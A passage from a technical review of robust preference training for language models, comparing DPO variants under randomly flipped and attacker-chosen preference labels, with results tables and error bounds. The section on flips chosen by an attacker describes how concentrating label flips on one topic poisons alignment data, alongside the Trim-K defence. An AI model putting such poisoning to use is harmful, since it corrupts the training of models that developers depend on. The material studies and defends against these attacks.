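| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The first three methods behave as the running example predicts, with cDPO below DPO and rDPO above it. Flips hardly harm the last two, but finding the flips can't be the main reason. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of them, and at least half of its flags fell on correct labels. PLC-DPO spread its corrections over correct and flipped pairs alike and did just as well. Both also beat DPO when there were no flips, so much of their success may come from preventing overconfidence in general. The consistency theorems for RW-DPO don't cover the settings that Luo and colleagues used for the language model.

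In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) limit the influence of suspicious pairs within each training batch. After the first 30% of training, their method mixes in the reversed loss for a few pairs that the policy strongly contradicts. It also softly caps the largest losses in the batch. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on about 27,000 safety comparisons, again with randomly flipped labels. Dr. DPO is an older method that guards against the worst plausible distribution of preferences.

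| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe responses, no flips | Unsafe responses, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.23% | 41.82% | 57.14% | 69.05% |
| rDPO | 46.54% | 42.96% | 57.77% | 65.65% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.41% | 52.93% | 17.04% | 31.95% |
| CompassDPO | 59.92% | 55.14% | 13.03% | 22.06% |

CompassDPO was the best of these methods at every flip rate. Liu and colleagues say it degrades more gracefully, but its win rate fell by 4.8 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO. It had most of its lead before any labels were flipped. Capping the large losses also helped more than mixing in reversed losses, which again suggests that these methods work mainly by preventing a few pairs from dominating training.

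### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker can do more damage than random noise with the same number of flips by concentrating them. If 100 of 1,000 comparisons concern medical advice, flipping 10% of all labels at random leaves about 90 of those 100 correct, while an attacker who can flip 100 labels can reverse every medical one.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that doesn't require finding the flipped labels. The paper studies policies that are linear in fixed features, for which flipping a label always shifts that pair's gradient by the same amount. This amount is $\beta$ times the distance between the two responses' features, so a developer can calculate it before training without knowing which label is correct. The method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ pairs with the largest possible shifts, where $K$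 is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

Let $s$ be the largest shift among the pairs that remain. If the attacker flips at most $K$ of the $N$ labels, the flipped pairs that remain can move the average gradient by no more than $Ks/(N-K)$, whichever labels the attacker chooses. Removing pairs also changes the gradient even when every label is correct, and the full bound includes this change. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels.

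Yang and colleagues tested the defence, Trim-K, on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured the KL divergence from a policy trained by DPO on the correct labels. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest shifts, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, since the defence removes the kind of pair the attacker chose. Against an attack designed to steer the policy towards a particular target, combining trimming with a penalty on moving away from the reference policy gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. With fewer flips, trimming could remove enough good data to outweigh its protection. The tests used linear policies over text features, not a language model trained to write.

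### Flips with fresh labels

None of these methods collects new judgements. Online training with fresh labels does, but those labels can be flipped too. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) derives guarantees for both offline and online training under the same kinds of error.

Part of their motivation is privacy. A preference label can reveal something personal, so a system may flip each label at random before recording it, so that nobody can be sure what a particular person chose. This is one case in which the flip rate is known, because the designer sets it. They also allow for corruption, where the label comes from an unknown and possibly hostile source with probability $\alpha$.

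Their offline algorithm modifies χPO, the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues. The online one modifies XPO, which explores and gets a new human label in each of $T$ rounds. If the corruption happens before the deliberate flips, the guarantees are

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\alpha\right)$$

for offline training and

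$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa_{\text{on}}\left(\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}}+\alpha\right)$$

for online training. The constant $\kappa_{\text{off}}$ depends on how well the dataset covers the comparator policy $\pi^*$, while $\kappa_{\text{on}}$ depends on coverability, the best coverage that any sampling distribution could provide. Both also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

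Randomly flipping labels with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies the statistical error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ in both settings, so the theory gives no reason to expect online training with fresh labels to be more sensitive to flips. Online training keeps whatever advantage it has from better coverage. However, this comparison is between upper bounds for different objectives, since the online bound includes the KL penalty and the offline one doesn't.

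The corruption term $\alpha$ doesn't shrink with more labels in either setting. Earlier work on the offline algorithm had proved only a bound with a term of order $\sqrt\alpha$. When 1% of labels are corrupt, $\sqrt\alpha$ is 0.1, whereas $\alpha$ is 0.01.

The order of the errors matters because of how the algorithm corrects for flips. It codes each label as $+1$ or $-1$, divides it by $1-2\varepsilon$, and fits the policy's preferences to the result with a squared loss. In the running example, the average recorded code is 0.48, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.6, the correct value for an 80% preference. If corruption enters after the deliberate flips, the division also enlarges the corruption, and the last term becomes $\alpha/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a flip rate of 0.3, the term is 2.5 times as large.

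When there are label flips but no corruption, Weng and colleagues use the likelihood function that Chowdhury and colleagues rejected, and prove that it achieves a nearly optimal rate both offline and online. These guarantees therefore don't require a special unbiased loss.

### When the labeller learns from wrong labels

The result can be very different when a learned labeller replaces fresh judgements. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test of DP3O with flipped labels in the offline dataset. The table gives average win rates, calculated as before.

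| Method | No flips | 30% flips | 45% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.26 | 49.13 | 37.62 |
| cDPO | 54.67 | 42.29 | 37.53 |
| rDPO | 58.30 | 55.01 | 37.05 |
| Reward distillation | 64.59 | 55.26 | 37.83 |
| DP3O | 67.95 | 59.60 | 39.89 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.24 | 40.85 | 19.34 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.84 | 44.15 | 12.80 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.69 | 54.40 | 11.33 |

With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat DPO but fell behind DP3O. It had lost 18 points, compared with 14 for DPO and 8 for DP3O. With 45% flipped, the offline methods barely improved on the starting model, beating it in 52% to 54% of comparisons. Iterative DPO became far worse than the starting model, winning only 24% of comparisons after the first round and 17% after the third.

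The policy became so much worse that the labeller must have systematically chosen bad responses as winners. A labeller that had learned nothing would choose at random, which would probably leave the policy about as good as it was. A systematic error like this can arise by chance when the data contains so little information. At a flip rate of 0.45, the labels for the dataset's 4,700 prompts carry no more information than about 47 correct labels.

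In the running example, a flip rate of 0.45 reduces the recorded preference for A from 80% to 53%. If the labeller learned to judge this kind of pair from 100 comparisons, the majority of them will favour B about 27% of the time. Iterative DPO uses only the labeller's choice of winner, so a slight, mistaken preference for B becomes unanimous in the new data. The policy learns to give more responses like B. In the next round, the same labeller compares those responses and picks the ones it rates highest, which are often the ones it overrates most.

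DP3O depends on a model fitted to the same flipped labels, but it didn't collapse. It uses the model's probabilities, so a 53% preference stays close to even. It also keeps some weight on the recorded labels and applies the model only to pairs from the dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute iterative DPO's failure to hard labels from an inaccurate model, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Running iterative DPO on the labeller's probabilities with the same flipped data would help separate them. The table also doesn't report variation between runs. Because the labels contain so little information, another random set of flips could have produced a much better labeller.

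Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment with movie reviews provides weaker evidence that a learned labeller adds risk. They trained GPT-2 Large to write positive completions of reviews, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped, and a sentiment classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1. DPO reached an average of 0.88, and PPO with a reward model fitted to the same labels reached 0.78. Without flips, both reached 0.99. But DPO's score had been 0.72 earlier in training, so a gap of 0.1 could easily depend on when training stopped. Using the rDPO loss raised DPO's score to 0.99, and using the corresponding loss for the reward model raised PPO's to 0.94. A developer who knows the flip rate can therefore reduce the harm from flipped labels in either kind of training.

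Fresh labels from people would still correct the policy eventually, though at a flip rate of 45% they would be expensive. Suppose the labeller wrongly predicts that people prefer B, and the policy now produces 10,000 new pairs like this one. The labeller will choose B every time. People whose labels have a 45% flip rate will choose A in about 53% of cases, and with 10,000 labels the chance of a majority for B is negligible. Their errors are independent, so they average out as labels accumulate, while the labeller's error stays the same.

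### Labels that change during training

An offline learner can also revise the recorded labels as it trains, and Zhang and colleagues mention two methods that do this. Iterative data smoothing, from Zhu and colleagues (2024), moves the labels towards the preferences a reward model has learned so far. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) update the labels while the policy trains, which reduces the influence of unreliable pairs.

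Suppose, for example, that each update moves a label one tenth of the way towards the model's current estimate, and that the model has correctly learned the recorded preference of 74% for A. After 20 updates, a label that named A falls from 100% to 77%, and one that named B rises from 0% to 65%. The model can no longer lower its loss by memorising individual labels. If the model has learned nothing about a pair and predicts 50%, the label also drifts towards 50%, and the pair gradually stops affecting training.

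This deals with the randomness of single labels but doesn't undo the flips. The labels in the example converge on 74%, not the true 80%, and recovering the true figure still requires knowing the flip rate. Pair-dependent flips are a greater problem. If raters usually mislabel one kind of response, the model learns their mistake, and the updates then move the few correct labels towards it. New judgements would reveal the mistake only if they came from people who didn't share it.
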